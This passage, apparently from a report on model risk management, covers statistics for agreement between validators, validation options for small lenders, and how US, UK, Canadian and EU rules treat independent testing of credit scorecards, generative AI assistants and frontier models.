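where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If both validators call 90% of findings minor and the rest serious, they will agree on 82% by chance. An observed agreement of 84% sounds high but gives a kappa of only 0.11. Ahmadi Achachlouei's planned pilot counts as a failure if kappa falls below 0.60 for any type of judgement that allows an estimate. Even a high kappa is no proof of good ratings, because two validators under the same pressure may both call a serious fault minor.

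Internal audit could read a few randomly chosen validations each year, since none of these figures can replace reading the work. It could follow every finding in them from discovery to closure and ask the validators what they left out.

### Small organisations

A lender with eight employees can't have a separate validation department, but it can stop people from approving their own changes, and most code-hosting services can enforce this automatically. The finance manager can keep the closed questions in an account that the developers can't open, and mark the answers against the lender's policies. If 59 randomly chosen answers contain no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 5%, at 95% confidence. Marking them takes about three hours at three minutes each.

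The lender can hire an outside tester for a few days before the first release and after major changes. The FDIC recommends a written scope of work and a staff member who can understand the results and make sure someone deals with them. Small firms could also test each other's assistants. Two firms might be lenient with each other, so a ring of three would work better, with A testing B, B testing C and C testing A.

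Small organisations can also save money by validating less often. *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* reports that American community banks don't have to validate their models every year, and that examiners won't criticise a bank solely for how often it validates if the frequency suits its risk. Testing a model each time the vendor changes it is more useful than testing it on a fixed date every year.

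Limiting what the assistant can do is often the cheapest way to reduce risk. If it can't open accounts, quote fees or make promises about loans, its mistakes will do less harm and the lender will have less to test. The lender can add these functions one at a time, when it can afford to validate them.

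## What supervisors and laws require

Most of the rules that call for independent validation are guidance, and most of the relevant laws let a company test its own model. British and Canadian bank supervisors expect, in guidance, that validators will be separate from developers. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it lets a lender assess its own credit-scoring system. American supervisors ask for some independence, in guidance that they do not enforce and that excludes generative AI. The regimes differ in whether they are binding, whether they cover generative AI, who must be independent of whom, and which tests they name.

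### The American guidance of April 2026

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC issued a joint text on 17 April 2026. The accompanying OCC bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the agency's examiners' handbook on model risk and a 1997 document on examining credit scoring models, which was the guidance written specifically for American lenders' scorecards.

The Federal Reserve expects the new text to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also matter to a smaller bank that relies on many complex models or does business that community banks usually don't. A $5 billion lender that makes every loan decision automatically could be one such bank.

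The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the definition of a model is narrower than in 2011. A model must now be a "complex" quantitative method, and the agencies exclude simple arithmetic, such as sums in a spreadsheet, and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A rule that declines every applicant under 18 is therefore not a model. JPMorgan's faulty VaR model would still count, even though it ran through spreadsheets, because VaR rests on statistical theory. The synthetic scorecard with one input and three bins is harder to classify, because its weights come from statistics but few people would call it complex.

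The work a model deserves depends on its materiality, which the Federal Reserve derives from exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much business decisions depend on the model's output, and a bank can measure it by the size of the portfolio. Purpose is what the model is for, and models that help meet regulatory requirements rank high. If a bank judges a model immaterial, it may do little more than list it and watch for signs that it is becoming important. Banks should also consider the combined risk from all their models, including errors that spread because several models use the same data or assumptions. If a lender's scorecard, pricing model and loss forecast all use one faulty income field, validators reviewing each model separately could each judge the problem small.

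The agencies say developers may test a model on data from outside the sample or from a later period, compare alternative assumptions, and check data quality. Validators may use back-testing, outlier analysis and comparison with other models. The agencies' text does not list any tests that every model must pass.

The guidance is also not binding. The agencies say they will not criticise a bank for departing from it, though they can still act if a bank breaks the law or manages model risk so badly that its practices become unsafe or unsound. For example, an examiner can't object merely because a lender skipped a recommended back-test, but could object if an untested scorecard exposed the lender to dangerous losses.

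Examiners now have less room for such objections. Sanneh (2026), in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*, reports that in August the two agencies directed examiners to focus on material financial risks. A scorecard that misprices half the loan book is clearly such a risk. An assistant that reveals 20 customers' balances might not be, because the bank would lose little money, although privacy law would still apply. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticism, warning that they could obstruct oversight as AI increases the risks to banks.

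Some binding American rules require validation. Under Regulation B, which implements the federal ban on credit discrimination, a lender that wants to use age in its scorecard must validate the scorecard by accepted statistical methods and revalidate it periodically. The lender may do both itself. The 2013 capital rule was stricter. It required the largest banks that calculated capital with their own models to keep validation independent of development or have an independent party review it.

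### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

When the agencies excluded generative AI, they promised to issue "in the near future" a request for information (a public call for comments) on banks' use of AI. Eight weeks later, Quartz (2026) still described the request as planned. On 4 November, the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners assess how banks use AI, particularly generative AI and agents.

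The OCC uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that US law previously called artificial intelligence, together with their potential, and cites an executive order from the previous month. The term therefore covers even an ordinary customer assistant. The OCC says it prepared the framework with the help of AI and that a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

The OCC's framework creates no duties for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Morrison Foerster advises that the framework still shows banks what examiners may look at, including whether a bank has written down what a system may and may not do, who can use it, which data it can access, and when a person must step in. A bank may rate each use by factors such as how easily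 someone could reverse a bad decision.

The OCC distinguishes two kinds of human control. With a "human in the loop", a person approves each output before anyone uses it. With a "human on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. This monitoring can miss serious errors. If the lender's assistant answers 5,000 questions a day and five of the answers contain a serious error, staff who read 200 answers at random have only about an 18% chance of seeing any of the five that day. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, monitoring may need to cover both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm.

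The OCC places testing and independent challenge in the part of the framework it calls "assurance", meaning evidence that controls continue to work. The range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how material the use is. The OCC adds that uses with more serious consequences may warrant more independent validation. It groups independent challenge with internal audit, though most banks keep the two separate.

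Under the framework, a bank may also adapt the independence of its work to how fast a system changes, how much its answers vary and how far it relies on outside suppliers. This could lead to better or worse testing. If a vendor updates its model every month, the bank can't wait six weeks for a full validation, so it needs a quick closed regression test prepared in advance by separate validators. But the bank could also cite the monthly updates as a reason to let developers approve their own work. Nearly all of the framework's suggestions are worded as things a bank "may" do, so an examiner who objected to that choice would have to show that it was unsafe.

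### The state examiners' guide

State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, often alongside a federal agency. In September 2026 the states' umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published a guide for their examiners. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the guide contains questions to ask, documents to request and tiers of risk. The guide covers generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026).

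The guide is likely to matter most to small banks, because almost all state-supervised banks fall below the federal guidance's $30 billion threshold. Examiners "may" use the material, so it is an inspection aid and not a new rule. Still, a small lender can learn from its questions which records to keep, and saving test results at the time is easier than reconstructing them for an inspection.

### Britain and Canada

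Since May 2024, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has applied its supervisory statement SS1/23 to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital. The statement's five principles cover how banks identify and rank models, govern them, develop and use them, validate them, and limit the damage from weak ones. Its definition of a model includes qualitative output and makes no exception for generative AI, so a bank could have to treat an AI customer assistant as a model.

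The PRA expects validators to work independently of the model's developers and owners. It also expects banks to verify that a model runs as designed, monitor its performance and revalidate it periodically. A supervisory statement is not law, but the PRA can take a bank's failure to meet these expectations into account when it uses its legal powers, for example to require more capital.

The statement also calls for a named senior manager to be responsible for the whole system of managing model risk. British rules hold such managers personally accountable for their areas, so an executive who ignores a validator's warning may later have to explain that decision to the regulator. This changes executives' incentives but does less for the validator, who still needs the executive to listen.

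Canada's Guideline E-23 will apply from 1 May 2027 to banks, insurers and other federally supervised financial institutions, without an asset threshold like the American one. Its definition of a model would not exclude generative systems. OSFI expects people independent of development to review models, with more demanding reviews for riskier ones. Like the PRA's statement, the guideline sets out a supervisor's expectations and is not a statute.

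### Credit scoring under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those that detect fraud, as high-risk. The duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Breaches of most of the Act's duties carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

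The Act covers credit scores for people but not for companies. It applies to generative AI that a lender uses to judge borrowers, but an assistant that only answers questions about fees is not high-risk. Its provider mainly has to make sure customers know they are dealing with a machine. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude some basic prediction methods from the definition of AI, so lenders and supervisors could disagree about whether the Act covers a small statistical scorecard.

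If the scorecard is covered, its developer must test it before release against measures and thresholds set in advance. The lender's release gate already works this way. The scorecard must also be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose, and the developer must keep monitoring it after release.

None of this requires an outside tester. The developer of a credit-scoring system, including a lender that builds its own scorecard, checks its own quality system and technical documents, declares that the product complies, and registers it in an EU database. For some biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, the Act requires an assessment by an independent "notified body" if the developer has not fully applied recognised EU standards.

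A lender must also assess how a credit-scoring system could affect people's fundamental rights before first using it, and may do this assessment itself too. The main outside check is the national financial supervisor, which can demand documents and investigate. But supervisors cannot examine every scorecard, and the evidence on banks' capital models shows how biased self-assessment can be.

| Regime | Is it binding? | Does it cover generative AI? | Who must be independent? | Which tests does it name? |
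|---|---|---|---|---|
| American guidance, April 2026 | No | No | Those who challenge a model, enough to stay objective | Tests on later data, back-tests, outlier analysis |
| OCC framework, November 2026 | No | Yes, mainly | Testers and validators, more so for serious uses | Range and rigour depend on the use |
| UK, SS1/23 | No, but the PRA expects banks to follow it | Yes, if the system meets the definition of a model | Validators, from developers and owners | Process verification, monitoring, periodic revalidation |
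| Canada, Guideline E-23 | No, but OSFI will expect institutions to follow it from May 2027 | Yes | Reviewers, from developers | Review and monitoring, scaled to risk |
| EU AI Act, credit scoring | Yes, from December 2027 | Yes, if it scores people | Nobody, because self-assessment is enough | Tests against thresholds set in advance, including accuracy and robustness |

### The dispute over leaving out generative AI

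The agencies left generative AI out of the 2026 guidance because it is new and changes quickly. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued in a speech that guidance should not stop banks from trying new tools, according to Tandem's *What Are the Regulators Saying About Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). She also said that banks were already applying their existing risk management to AI.

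The worry about premature rules is reasonable. If supervisors had written detailed tests in 2023, they might have asked banks to report scores on a public benchmark, which would have been little help in judging how a particular assistant treats customers. Banks would have spent money producing the required score, and some would have done no further testing. The 2026 text also relies heavily on comparing outputs with real outcomes, which works for loan defaults but not for most of an assistant's answers.

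Critics reply that leaving a technology out of guidance does not remove the risk. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, accepts that regulators consider definitive guidance impractical while the technology is changing so quickly, but insists that banks must still confront the dangers. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, predicts that examiners will ask banks how they test and monitor generative AI and who challenges it. Banks would then need to have answers, though they could choose what those were. The article also notes that GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the 2011 guidance was legally a rule. Banks may therefore feel as much pressure to follow a document called guidance as one called a rule.

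The exclusion also produces an odd ranking of risks. The guidance covers a statistical scorecard used for every loan but not an agent that can move customers' money. Systems that combine covered and excluded models are awkward too. Suppose a language model reads applicants' payslips and passes their incomes to the scorecard. A validator should check the quality of the scorecard's inputs, including those incomes, but the guidance doesn't cover the tool that produced them.

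Some of the industry seems comfortable with a wider scope. In *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking*, the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, calls many of the core principles of model risk management a good starting point for generative AI. *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) similarly argues that examiners already have some of the tools they need. The British definition of a model has been wide enough to include generative systems since 2024, and the PRA did not have to write separate tests for them first.

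The argument against prescribing tests is much stronger than the argument for excluding generative AI from the principles. A required benchmark could be obsolete within a year, but the principle that someone other than the developer should test a system before customers use it would still apply to new models. Including generative AI would not have bound banks to anything, because the guidance contains no enforceable requirements. That also limits what including it could have achieved, because a careless bank could have ignored the principles for its AI assistant, as it can for its scorecard.

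The OCC's framework fills part of the gap and shows that a regulator could write usable general advice on generative AI less than seven months after the agencies called the subject too new for their guidance. But the framework advises only the OCC's examiners, so a bank under another federal supervisor may face different questions about the same assistant.

### Outside evaluation of the most capable models

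A lender can validate its own assistant but not the training of the underlying language model, so it also depends on the rules for that model's developer. The EU's AI Act sets extra duties for developers of general-purpose models that could pose large-scale risks. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model and carry out and document adversarial (red-team) testing, but the Act does not require outsiders to do this work.

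The voluntary code of practice goes further. Companies that sign it agree to use independent outside evaluators, with the two exceptions described earlier. A company can use the exception for being unable to find a qualified evaluator only if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. The code also asks companies to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release. It lists many possible tests, including question sets, tasks, red-teaming and studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous.

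These exceptions leave the company considerable discretion, because it initially judges whether a new model is similar enough to an older one and whether an applicant is qualified. Even an honest search might well fail, since qualified evaluators are scarce. A company that does not sign the code must still meet the Act's requirements but can propose another way to do so.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It may evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's information is insufficient or the Commission suspects a large-scale risk. A developer that refuses access risks a fine. This power is the closest these laws come to compulsory outside evaluation, but the Commission chooses when to use it and doesn't have to test each model before release.

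California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than $10^{26}$ operations to train, ten times the European level. Such a developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must also report how much outside evaluators were involved, though the law does not require it to hire any. A developer that breaks the law or makes false statements about its risks can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits of developers' compliance, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

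New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state amended it after passage to follow California's law closely, so it too requires developers to disclose the role of outside evaluators but does not require them to use any. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, whereas California allows 15 days for incidents that pose no immediate danger to life.

Disclosure helps a lender compare vendors if the lender asks how each model was evaluated. A developer could truthfully report a third-party evaluation whether the outside team spent eight weeks with full access to the model or five days with only a chat window. The lender can make its contract depend on details such as who chose the tests and whether the vendor could block the report. In the EU, the AI Act also entitles companies that build on a general-purpose model to documentation of its capabilities and limitations. The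 lender can use the documentation to plan its own tests, but the developer does not have to include the outside evaluators' report.
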